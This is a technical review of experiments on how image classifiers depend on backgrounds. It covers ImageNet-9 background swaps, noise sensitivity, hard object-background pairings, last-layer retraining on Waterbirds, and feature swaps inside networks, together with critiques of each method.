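A changed answer is stronger evidence that the background matters than an unchanged answer is that it doesn't. Suppose the score for "albatross" is 4 points above the next highest score when the bird is over the sea, and 1 point above it when the bird is over a meadow. Changing the background has removed three quarters of the lead, but the classifier answers "albatross" both times. Most of these experiments count correct answers, so they miss such changes.

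### Removing and swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

To make ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues selected photographs with exactly one annotated bounding box and edited them in seven ways. For some versions they used the box, and for others they traced the object's outline with GrabCut, a segmentation algorithm from 2004. The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained on all the ImageNet photographs of the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11.1 per cent.

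| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From another photograph of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Cut out and pasted | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | Always from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
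| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 34.0% |

Pasting a bird onto the background of another bird photograph lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. This is the control for traces left by pasting. Using a background from a random class instead lowers accuracy by another 14.3 points, which those traces can't easily explain.

The network also does far better than chance when the object is gone, though how much better depends on how the object is removed. It scores 22 points higher with a black silhouette, which still shows the object's shape, than with a black box. Even the size of a filled-in box provides some information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black, which could not have learned anything about backgrounds, scored about 23 per cent on the two box versions.

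Classifiers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes seem to depend less on the background. A ResNet-50 trained this way was 6.0 points less accurate on random backgrounds than on same-class ones, and across five such models the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training data could explain the smaller gap, but neither had much effect. The ResNet-50 was hardly better at ignoring misleading backgrounds than the network in the table, since it scored almost the same on random backgrounds (76.3 per cent). Its gap was smaller because it gained less from helpful backgrounds, scoring only 82.3 per cent on same-class ones.

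Xiao and colleagues then searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. This figure can be high even if each background rarely misleads the classifier. If each of 3,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.07 per cent chance of doing so, 88 per cent of objects would still have at least one that did. The success rates of individual backgrounds are more informative. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52 per cent of objects from other classes as insects, although most insect backgrounds were much less effective.

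They also estimated that a network trained on the smaller, original set needs the background to classify about 35 per cent of images correctly. They counted the images that it classified correctly when whole but got wrong when the object was placed on a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because a random background can mislead the network as well as fail to help it, and some of the objects were cut out roughly. The same network's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points even when the new background came from an image of the same class.

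### Noise on the object or around it

Replacing a background adds new content to an image, while noise only degrades what is already there. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise either to the object or to everything else in images from RIVAL10, their collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outlined objects. They froze each network and trained a new linear head for the ten classes, so the results describe the network's features with that new head, not the original classifier.

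Some networks tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls. To allow for this, the researchers defined relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is their mean. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean. A network that scores 60 per cent with a noisy object and 80 per cent with a noisy background has an RFS of 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A more robust network that scores 90 and 95 per cent has the same RFS, 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. A negative RFS means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

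On average, all the networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), far below that of ordinary ResNets. This suggests that the audits of robust ResNet-50s overstate how much ordinary ones rely on spurious features. Networks trained by contrastive methods, which learn to match two views of a picture or a picture and its caption, also had lower RFS than those trained on labels.

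With weak noise, some transformers had a lower RFS than the ResNets. As the noise grew stronger, the transformers' RFS rose while the ResNets' stayed about level. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention away from a corrupted region, but this experiment measured accuracy, not attention. Training also affected RFS. DeiT, which has the same architecture as the original ViT but was trained on ImageNet-1K with heavy augmentation, had a much lower RFS than ViT, whose training included the larger ImageNet-21K. Larger patches also lowered RFS.

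Results varied widely by class in most of the networks. For ships and birds, noise on the background often hurt classification more than noise on the object. Heatmaps for selected photographs highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. But the heatmaps revealed little about how the networks differed, because they overlapped with the objects to a similar degree in all of them, even where RFS differed widely.

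### Depth and unusual scenes

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, asked whether networks with more layers separate objects from their backgrounds more fully. They tested seven ResNets trained on ImageNet, with 6 to 152 layers, using cut-out objects from 27 categories. They placed the objects on a plain white background, in a scene usual for the object, or in an unusual one. They counted an answer as correct if the object was among the network's five most probable classes. For comparison, they showed 38 people similar pictures for 32 milliseconds each.

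People did best on white backgrounds, worse on usual scenes and worst on unusual ones. The networks also did worst on unusual scenes, but they did at least as well on usual scenes as on white. The 6-layer network did better on usual scenes than on white, so it must have used the scenery. The difference in performance between usual and unusual scenes was largest for the networks with 6 and 10 layers and shrank with depth.

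Adding noise to the object alone reduced accuracy modestly when the background was usual and severely when it was unusual. Adding noise to an unusual background raised accuracy. Both results are consistent with a classifier that adds up evidence from the object and the background.

They also slid a grey square across each picture and recorded how much the correct class's logit changed. Covering the background changed the logit less in deeper networks. But on white and usual backgrounds, covering the object also changed it less, so deeper networks may be less sensitive to a grey square anywhere in the picture. The narrowing gap between scenes has a similar weakness, because deeper networks are more accurate overall, and a network that makes few errors can't have a large gap.

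The researchers got more direct evidence by training networks with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers from scratch on about 9,000 animal photographs, using either the whole image or only the animal, cut out from its background. The two shallowest networks reached their final accuracy in fewer passes through the data when trained on the cut-outs. The deeper ones benefited little, as one would expect if they learn to separate the animal from the background themselves.

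Seijdel and colleagues conclude that segmentation improves gradually as layers are added, rather than happening at a single moment. They compared whole networks of different depths, so their result is compatible with the probes that found figure-ground information peaking halfway through a transformer.

### Eight objects on eight backgrounds

The worst-background search in ImageNet-9 used one network to choose a new background for every object. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) tested whether images that follow a fixed rule, such as "trucks always on the sea", are hard for classifiers in general.

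Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, with 100 examples of each kind. Every object was 134 pixels long on its longer side and centred in a 224-pixel picture. Li made 100 composites for each of the 64 combinations of object and background, 6,400 in all. A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. They all use the same objects and backgrounds equally often and differ only in which objects go with which backgrounds.

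The 40 classifiers each came from a different architecture family, including convolutional networks and transformers, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 63.1 to 88.9 per cent. Li split them into two halves of similar strength, using one to find the hardest pairing and the other to compare it with 200 random pairings. For each object, Li added up a classifier's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes that belong to it, and took the object with the highest total as the classifier's answer.

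The table shows five of the eight objects. Each number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on a plain grey background, averaged over the 20 classifiers used to determine the pairing.

| Object | Sky | Clouds | Tree | Grass | Snow | Sea | Concrete wall | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −39.4 | −44.1 | −30.2 | −36.5 | −26.9 | −51.3 |
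| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −18.9 | −10.9 | −21.4 | −14.8 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −14.1 | −23.9 | −20.3 | −23.7 | −2.0 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| Train | −2.1 | −1.8 | −3.3 | −3.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

Aeroplanes are almost as easy to recognise on clouds as on grey, but accuracy falls by 51 points on buildings. Clutter cannot fully explain this, because snow is about as plain as clouds and still lowers accuracy by 30 points. Accuracy for cats is highest on concrete walls, which appear in COCO's cat photographs more often than any of the other seven backgrounds. However, how often an object and a background appear together does not fully predict accuracy. About 37 per cent of COCO's aeroplane photographs include a building and only 1 per cent include snow, yet buildings lower accuracy more. Presumably those buildings stand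 at the edge of an airfield and do not fill the frame behind the aircraft.

Some of the variation between rows may come from the scoring. The score for "dog" adds up the probabilities of 118 ImageNet classes, while the score for "aeroplane" uses only one, so an ambiguous image is more likely to be labelled "dog". But "train" also has one class, and its score hardly drops on any background, so the number of classes cannot explain all of the variation.

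The hardest pairing put aeroplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea, cats on grass, buses on concrete walls, horses on snow, trains on trees, cars on clouds and dogs on sky. On the original photographs, it lowered the second half's mean accuracy from 49.8 to 42.4 per cent. This was not yet good evidence, because choosing the worst of 40,320 pairings on the same photographs exaggerates its effect. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident of a fall of only 1.3 points, below the 3-point threshold set in advance.

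Li therefore repeated the test on 1,600 new photographs with the same pairing. Mean accuracy was 50.3 per cent over the random pairings and 43.7 per cent on the hardest one, a fall of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. On a third set of photographs, the fall was 7.1 points.

These tests also had to rule out the pasting itself as the cause. Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than 8. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 classifiers passed, and the result above is for those 14. The check measures only the net change, so a classifier that gained 30 correct answers and lost 30 others would pass. It could also miss an effect of visible edges, because an aeroplane pasted back onto its own sky has a less visible edge than one pasted onto brick. However, including all 20 classifiers or blurring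 the edges made almost no difference to the fall.

Two combinations account for about 70 per cent of the total effect for the eight objects. On the new photographs, accuracy fell by 22.9 points for aeroplanes on buildings and by 13.9 points for trucks on the sea, compared with the same objects over the random pairings. Without these two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6, which does not meet Li's criterion for transfer. The search over all pairings also added little, since the hardest of the 200 random pairings lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. The study is therefore good evidence that different classifiers share a few strong background effects, but weak evidence of a general ranking of hard combinations.

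All 14 classifiers did worse on the hardest pairing. VGG-16, from 2014, lost 11.5 points, while the newer FocalNet-B lost only 1.8. More accurate ImageNet classifiers generally lost less, and so did those trained on more data than ImageNet-1K. Xiao and colleagues found a similar trend in 2020. Better ImageNet models had a smaller accuracy gap between images with same-class backgrounds and images with random ones, even though they were also better at classifying the background alone.

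### Is using the background an error?

Functional separation would prevent a classifier from using the background even when it helps. Suppose that a distant bird's shape makes a hawk twice as likely as an albatross. If 90 per cent of albatross photographs show the sea and only 5 per cent of hawk photographs do, then seeing the sea multiplies the odds for "albatross" by 18. The combined odds are 9 to 1 for "albatross", so a classifier that ignored the sea would usually be wrong about such pictures. In a collection where both birds appear over the sea equally often, the sea favours neither bird. A classifier that still multiplies the odds by 18 will mistake most distant hawks over the sea for albatrosses. Whether using the sea is an error therefore depends on which photographs the classifier is used on.

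Many researchers consider the background a source of error and try to suppress it. They train networks to give more weight to the object's pixels, or they alter the backgrounds of the training images. Xiao and colleagues altered the backgrounds, and their results can be used to estimate how much suppression reduces performance. All three networks here are ResNet-50s trained on sets of equal size.

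| Training images | Accuracy on unedited photographs | On same-class backgrounds | On random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Pasted onto same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Pasted onto random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

Training on random backgrounds lowers accuracy on unedited photographs from 86.0 to 73.2 per cent. Most of this loss comes from pasting, because training on pasted images with suitable backgrounds also lowers accuracy, to 75.0 per cent. Removing the background information accounts for only about 2 points of the loss, and it raises accuracy on random backgrounds by 20 points. This is a strong case for suppressing background information, at least for nine broad classes and objects that are mostly easy to see.

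Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, argue that not every frequent combination of object and background is spurious. They propose modelling the two separately, so that a classifier can use the context when it is informative. In one experiment, they trained separate networks on whole images, on crops of the object and on images with the object masked out. The background networks reached 73.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and 97.8 per cent on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong links between object and background. However, their masks left the object's outline visible, and the silhouettes in ImageNet-9 show how much an outline can reveal. They also used the true label to find the object in the ImageNet images.

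Combining the object network with the whole-image network raised accuracy on FungiTastic, a collection of mushroom species, from 43.2 to 48.3 per cent. Combining two whole-image networks gave 48.5 per cent, so the gain may come merely from having two networks. Written records of the habitat are better evidence that context helps. Using them to adjust the probabilities of a network given only the mushroom raised its accuracy from 44.0 to 48.2 per cent. The association between species and habitat is not accidental, because some species grow only in certain places.

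*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) presents their later method, which doesn't need the true label. A detector proposes boxes and gives each an object score, which measures how much its contents look like an object of any kind. The classifier then labels the crop from each box and the whole image. The method multiplies the classifier's confidence in each crop's label by that crop's object score, and its confidence in the whole image's label by the highest object score. It keeps the label with the largest product. For example, if the best crop has the highest object score, 0.8, and a confidence of 0.5, its product is 0.40. A confidence of 0.7 for the whole image gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the method keeps the whole image's label.

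The table gives the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt without further training. CounterAnimal contains photos of animals on common and rare backgrounds, and ObjectNet contains photos of household objects in unusual places and positions. The last column gives the accuracy with an ordinary center crop.

| Test images | Whole image | Object crop | Combined | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
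| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

The combination does about as well as the better of its two parts on most of these sets. It is less clear that context explains this. Cropping removes background, but it also enlarges the object, and average pooling gives a larger object more weight. A centre crop, made without locating the object, achieves most of the gain on ObjectNet and on rare animal backgrounds. Locating the object makes a big difference only on ImageNet-A. On Hard ImageNet, the object crop loses 5 points, but Janouskova and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detector picking out the wrong thing rather than to missing context.

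Backgrounds can also mislead the combined method, because it can still choose the whole-image network's answer when that network is confidently wrong. In Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, each breed has one kind of background in training and a different one in testing. A ConvNeXt trained on whole images scored 37.9 per cent, one trained on crops scored 94.3, and the combination scored 83.0.

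For large, clearly visible objects, the evidence favours the view that classifiers suppress the background. None of Li's 64 combinations raised accuracy by more than 1.3 points over a plain grey background, so even a fitting background barely helped. The case for context is strongest when the object alone is ambiguous, as with mushroom species, but standard tests contain few such pictures.

### Why edited images do not locate the mixing

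Two networks can respond identically to a new background for different reasons. Suppose both use average pooling and an albatross fills a fifth of the grid. Over the sea, the "albatross" score exceeds the rival class's score by 12 at the bird's locations and by 2 elsewhere, so the difference for the whole image is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Someone then replaces the sea with a meadow.

| | Lead on the bird | Lead on the meadow | Lead for the image |
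|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 12 | −1.75 | 1 |
| Network B | −3 | 2 | 1 |

Changing the background reduces the bird class's lead over its rival from 4 to 1 in both networks. In network A, the vectors over the bird stay the same, and object and background mix only when pooling averages them. In network B, earlier layers have already mixed information about the meadow into the bird's vectors. Averaging only the vectors at the bird's locations would give network A a lead of 12 and make network B choose the rival. Comparing the networks' outputs may not reveal this difference, however many new backgrounds are tested.

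Edited images also do not show whether the meadow lowers the score through overlapping feature directions or through the head's weights.

Measurements inside the network can narrow the possibilities, but so far they conflict. Karjauv found that hiding the background hardly changed the classes read from object locations, as in network A, while Vilas and her co-authors found a large drop in a transformer. Seijdel and colleagues mapped total activation strength at each layer and found that it weakened in the background towards the end of the deeper networks, though even weak activations can affect the scores.

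Moayeri and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the head from that of the features. They painted the backgrounds grey and trained a new linear head on the resulting image vectors. Only the transformers regained high accuracy. In the ResNets, removing the background apparently changed the image vector in a way that no linear head could correct. But a grey background is unusual, and it may have altered the vectors over the object as much as the loss of the scene did.

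## Changing the features or the classification head

Researchers can also change the network itself by refitting the classification head on frozen features, removing or replacing some of the features, or penalising the use of the background during training. These experiments test whether the classifier uses the background information in its features, and whether it needs to.

Most of these studies use the Waterbirds dataset, where a classifier can score well on average and still fail on the few birds shown against a mismatched background. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier gets wrong most often.

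### Refitting the head on balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a procedure called deep feature reweighting, better known as last-layer retraining:

1. Train the whole network as usual on the unbalanced training set. For Waterbirds, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Freeze all layers below the head and discard the head.
3. Take held-out images with known backgrounds. Keep the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
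4. Fit a new logistic regression to the image vectors of these photographs. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat this with ten random samples and average the weights.

With the new head, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, and mean accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. The mean weights the groups by their share of the training set, so it mostly reflects birds on matching backgrounds, where using the background helps. Group DRO, which trains the entire network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 per cent and needed background labels for the whole training set.

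The old head fails because it relies on the background. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and a bird's own features add 2 to the log-odds for "waterbird". In the training set, water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds (95 against 5 per cent). If bird and background features are independent within each class, the best head adds ln 19 = 2.94 for water and subtracts 2.94 for land. A waterbird over land then gets 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, so the classifier predicts "landbird". In the balanced set, water is equally common behind both classes, so the best weight for the background is zero. The same bird then gets 2, and the classifier predicts "waterbird".

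Held-out images work much better for this than rebalanced training images. Neural collapse is a possible reason, but Hill and colleagues found no strong collapse on Waterbirds.

### Were the bird features already there?

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ordinary training produces good features for the bird, but the head gives too much weight to the background. As evidence, they trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested it on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

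| Training images | Test birds on land or water | Test birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched birds recognises birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on birds on grey. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the correlation in ResNet-18, which relied mostly on the foreground when the correlation was low and increasingly on the background as it rose.

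The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned from Waterbirds to associate water with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on natural backgrounds is about as low as that of the network trained at 95 per cent. Some of the errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from unfamiliar or cluttered scenery, or from associations learned on ImageNet.

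Pretraining also casts doubt on the conclusion, because ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and the network may have learned its bird features before it saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a small ResNet-20 on artificial images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95, 99 or 100 per cent of cases.

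At 100 per cent, the network relied entirely on the digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. A new logistic regression on its frozen features still classified the bottom half well when it contained other digits or clothing, but not when it contained cars and trucks. At 95 and 99 per cent, the regression worked well for all three. A network can thus fail to learn the intended features properly if a much simpler shortcut never fails in training, though here one mismatched image in a hundred was enough to prevent this.

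Two more results suggest that the problem is mainly in the head. On Waterbirds, the logits for a composite image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, as one would expect if the head adds two largely separate contributions. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO.

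### New heads for an ImageNet network

The same procedure reduces an ImageNet classifier's dependence on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted heads for the nine classes of ImageNet-9. A head fitted to unedited photographs scored 92 per cent on objects on black backgrounds and 86 per cent on objects on random backgrounds. Fitting the head to composites with random backgrounds improved both scores substantially. Fitting to composites also helped when the new backgrounds were paintings, so the head had not just adapted to one set of scenes. Fitting the head to composites and unedited photographs together lowered accuracy on unedited photographs only slightly.

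All these test images contain pasted objects or black backgrounds, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to cut-outs. The images with painting backgrounds do not rule this out, because their objects are pasted too.

An experiment on texture shows how much the features limit a new head. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when a picture's shape and texture belong to different classes, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Refitting the head of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised its shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0 to 65.1 per cent. Training the whole network on the altered images gave a shape bias of 81.4 per cent, so learning new features was much more effective than reweighting the existing ones. Refitting the head may have succeeded on Waterbirds partly because the task only involves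 distinguishing two broad kinds of bird.

### Selecting channels with bird outlines

If separate channels encoded bird and background, deleting the background channels would work as well as refitting the head on balanced data. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested this with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that they did not train further on Waterbirds. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a channel's value, and outlined the birds with a segmentation model. The score of channel i is

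sᵢ = (mean of |attribution| over bird pixels) − (mean of |attribution| over background pixels)

averaged over the training images. They kept the channels with the highest scores and fitted a head to the usual unbalanced training set.

| Features given to the head | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 channels | 60.2% |
| The 100 channels with the highest scores | 67.7% |
| The 300 highest after a random rotation of the feature space | 55.8% |
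| The "bird" part of a learned linear re-coding | 78.7% |
| The first 20 principal components of that part | 81.7% |
| All channels, with a head fitted to balanced images | 82.9% |

Selecting channels closes only a third of the gap between the first and last rows. Selection did worse after the random rotation, so bird and background are aligned with single channels to some extent. But many channels must respond to both. Suppose one channel equals a + b and another a − b, where a is the amount of bird and b the amount of water. Deleting either channel leaves some water in the other, while adding the two cancels the water and gives 2a.

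The linear re-coding looks for such combinations. It maps the image vector z to three shorter vectors: z_y, from which a classifier predicts the bird, z_c, from which another predicts the background, and z_n for everything else. Training minimises

L = CE(bird) + CE + 10‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 · HSIC(z_y, z_c)

CE is the cross-entropy loss of each classifier, ẑ is the reconstruction of z from all three parts, and HSIC measures the strength of statistical dependence between two vectors. The researchers repeated images from the rare groups so that all four groups had equal weight. A linear head on a linear re-coding is equivalent to a linear head on the original 2,048 channels, so those channels already allowed a linear head with 81.7 per cent worst-group accuracy. Finding that head required background labels, as last-layer retraining does.

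This is good evidence that linear directions can largely separate bird from background in ResNet-50. It does not show that the directions are at right angles, because HSIC penalises statistical dependence, not the angle between directions.

In RegNetY, a convolutional network also fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, selecting channels improved worst-group accuracy even with 1,000 channels. In DINOv2, which learns without labels, keeping the highest-scoring channels lowered it, and the scores varied less from channel to channel than in RegNetY. Re-coding helped in DINOv2 too, so its individual channels probably mix object and background information, even though some combinations of channels separate the two better.

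The best score here, 82.9 per cent, is 10 points below that of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 had trained on Waterbirds before they froze it. Training on a biased dataset may therefore have improved the bird features while also making the head rely more on the background. Part of the difference could also come from the penalty Kirichenko and colleagues put on the weights, since Darbinyan and colleagues used none. The 82.9 per cent score also varied by almost 4 points between runs.

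Background labels can also fail to identify the features the head uses. Vitry and colleagues report that the spurious directions a frozen model relies on can differ from the annotated ones.

### Swapping the background inside the network

Refitting the head does not show which positions in the picture's grid the background affects. In the earlier example, a new background changed only the vectors over the background in network A and only those over the bird in network B, yet the class scores changed in the same way in both networks.

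Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used a test that can distinguish these cases. They ran two versions of an image through the same classifier, with the same bird on a land background and on a water background. At one layer, they replaced the vectors at background locations in the first run with those from the second, then let the first run continue. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the features from the two runs and M is 1 at background locations and 0 elsewhere, the mixed features are

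h̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ h⁺ + M ⊙ h⁻

They repeated this separately at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16, and computed two measures at each. The first, locality, is the share of the difference between the runs that lies at background locations:

L = Σᵤ M(u)‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖ / Σᵤ ‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖

The sums run over all locations u, including the class token in a transformer. The second, withdrawability, measures how much of the background's effect the swap undoes. If z is the original logit of the predicted class, z⁻ the logit with the other background and z̃ the logit after the swap, then

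W = (z − z̃) / (z − z⁻)

Suppose the logit for "albatross" is 8 with a sea background and 5 with a meadow background. If swapping the background vectors at an early layer lowers the logit from 8 to 5.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the same swap at a late layer lowers it only to 7.6, W is 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13.

Wang and Lu define lock-in as W being at most 0.2 at three successive points. They studied only images in which changing the background lowered the logit by at least 0.5. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, each of the two spurious features matches the type of car in 95 per cent of training images, and the figures for this dataset cover both features.

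| | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs with lock-in | 90.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| Median depth of lock-in | 61% | 57% | 66% | 62% |
| Locality declined before lock-in | 84.7% | 88.5% | 79.6% | 82.9% |

After roughly 60 per cent of the network's depth, replacing the vectors over the background no longer undoes most of the background's effect. Swaps at random locations, or with another background of the same kind, did not produce this pattern. Enlarging the swapped region delayed this lock-in but did not prevent it. Using randomly chosen backgrounds instead of the opposite kind gave similar lock-in depths, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs.

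In a class-token transformer, W has to reach zero at the end because the swap never includes the class token. But a lock-in at 57 per cent of the depth is much earlier than this requires.

The ResNet-50 result is surprising because spreading alone would not produce it. At the final grid, the image's logit is the mean of the local logits, so W is exactly the share of the change that comes from background locations. It is 1 for network A and 0 for network B. If W is still below 0.2 at this grid, the few vectors over the bird must account for more than four fifths of the background's net effect. If the background's effect were instead the same at all 49 locations and the bird filled 10 of them, W would be 39/49 = 0.80.

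The locality results raise the same difficulty. Wang and Lu count locality as declined once it drops to half its initial value. If a bird fills a fifth of the grid and the difference between the runs is equally large everywhere, L is 0.8. For L to drop to 0.5, the vectors over the bird would have to change four times as much as those over the replaced background. By contrast, hiding the background hardly changed the top classes at object locations in Karjauv's experiment with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Training on Waterbirds and selecting images in which the background matters could explain some of the discrepancy, but the size of the effect needs independent replication.

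### Resetting the background features

Wang and Lu also used the swap to correct predictions. Their method, Evidence Reset, keeps the classifier frozen and trains two small networks. One chooses a layer for each image, and the other deletes the vectors at background locations in that layer and fills them in from the remaining ones. The training targets come from the paired images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

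| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6% | 77.0% | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| Retrained head | 89.2% | 90.4% | 64.9% | 67.5% |
| Background edited in the image | 84.6% | 86.8% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 90.6% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| Reset at a chosen layer | 93.1% | 94.5% | 76.0% | 78.6% |

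The reset needs a background mask for every test image, while a retrained head needs background labels only for the images used to fit it. A mask for Waterbirds also shows where the bird is. The ResNet-50 with a retrained head scores 89.2 per cent here, but it scored 92.9 per cent in the original study, almost the same as the reset's 93.1. The comparison on Waterbirds therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers retrained the head.

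The advantage is larger on UrbanCars, about 11 points. Retraining may be harder there because the new head has to discount two shortcuts at once. An ensemble of last layers, designed for several shortcuts, did better than a single retrained head, reaching 70.6 per cent with ResNet-50 and 73.6 per cent with ViT-B/16.

Wang and Lu argue that a late correction can change the prediction without removing the dependence on the background. To support this, they measure the normalised cue residual, which is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction for the other background, divided by the distance between the two original predictions. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the residual is 0.63 for the retrained head and 0.15 for the reset.

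This measure penalizes a good head. Suppose the original classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 over water and 0.40 over land, and a new head gives 0.90 for both. The new head does not depend on the background, but its prediction is still far from 0.40, so it gets a high residual. The paper also lists a score of 0.90 for the unmodified classifier, which should score 1 by the paper's definition. Worst-group accuracy is the safer basis for comparison.

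Correction also remains possible after lock-in. When Wang and Lu applied the reset only after lock-in, at the best layer for each image, ResNet-50 still reached 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 94.1 per cent for the best earlier layers.

### Directions and locations

Last-layer retraining can succeed even when swapping the vectors at the background's locations fails, because retraining changes how the head weights directions, while the swap only replaces the vectors at those locations. Suppose each vector in the final grid has one coordinate for the bird and one for the background. The 10 vectors over an albatross are (5, 5) over the sea and (5, −5) over a meadow, and the other 39 are (0, 0) in both cases. Swapping those 39 vectors changes nothing, so W is 0. The image vector is (1.02, 1.02) over the sea and (1.02, −1.02) over the meadow. A head with weights (1, 0) gives the same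 logit for both.

Background information can also be present at every location and still be easy to separate by direction. Averaging over the locations preserves the two coordinates, so a new head can still give the second one a weight of zero.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a single channel has the value 5 over the bird, 2 over the sea and 0 over a meadow. No linear head can separate bird from sea, because it receives only one number, but someone who knows the bird's outline can replace the sea's 2s with the meadow's 0s. Retraining therefore tests whether the image vector distinguishes object from background. The swap tests whether the two are still in different places at a given layer.

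### Background information that the classifier does not use

Experiments with a retrained head suggest that a network can encode the background without using it. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026) compared a biased model, which had learned a shortcut, with one trained without that bias. It first used automatic concept discovery to find the visual patterns behind the shortcut in the biased model. The same patterns were separable in the unbiased model, and they predicted the label again once the researchers restored the biased distribution. Weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them. The patterns could be traced through most layers and weakened only in the final stage. This is compatible with an earlier lock-in, because a pattern can remain detectable at its original location after its effect has spread elsewhere.

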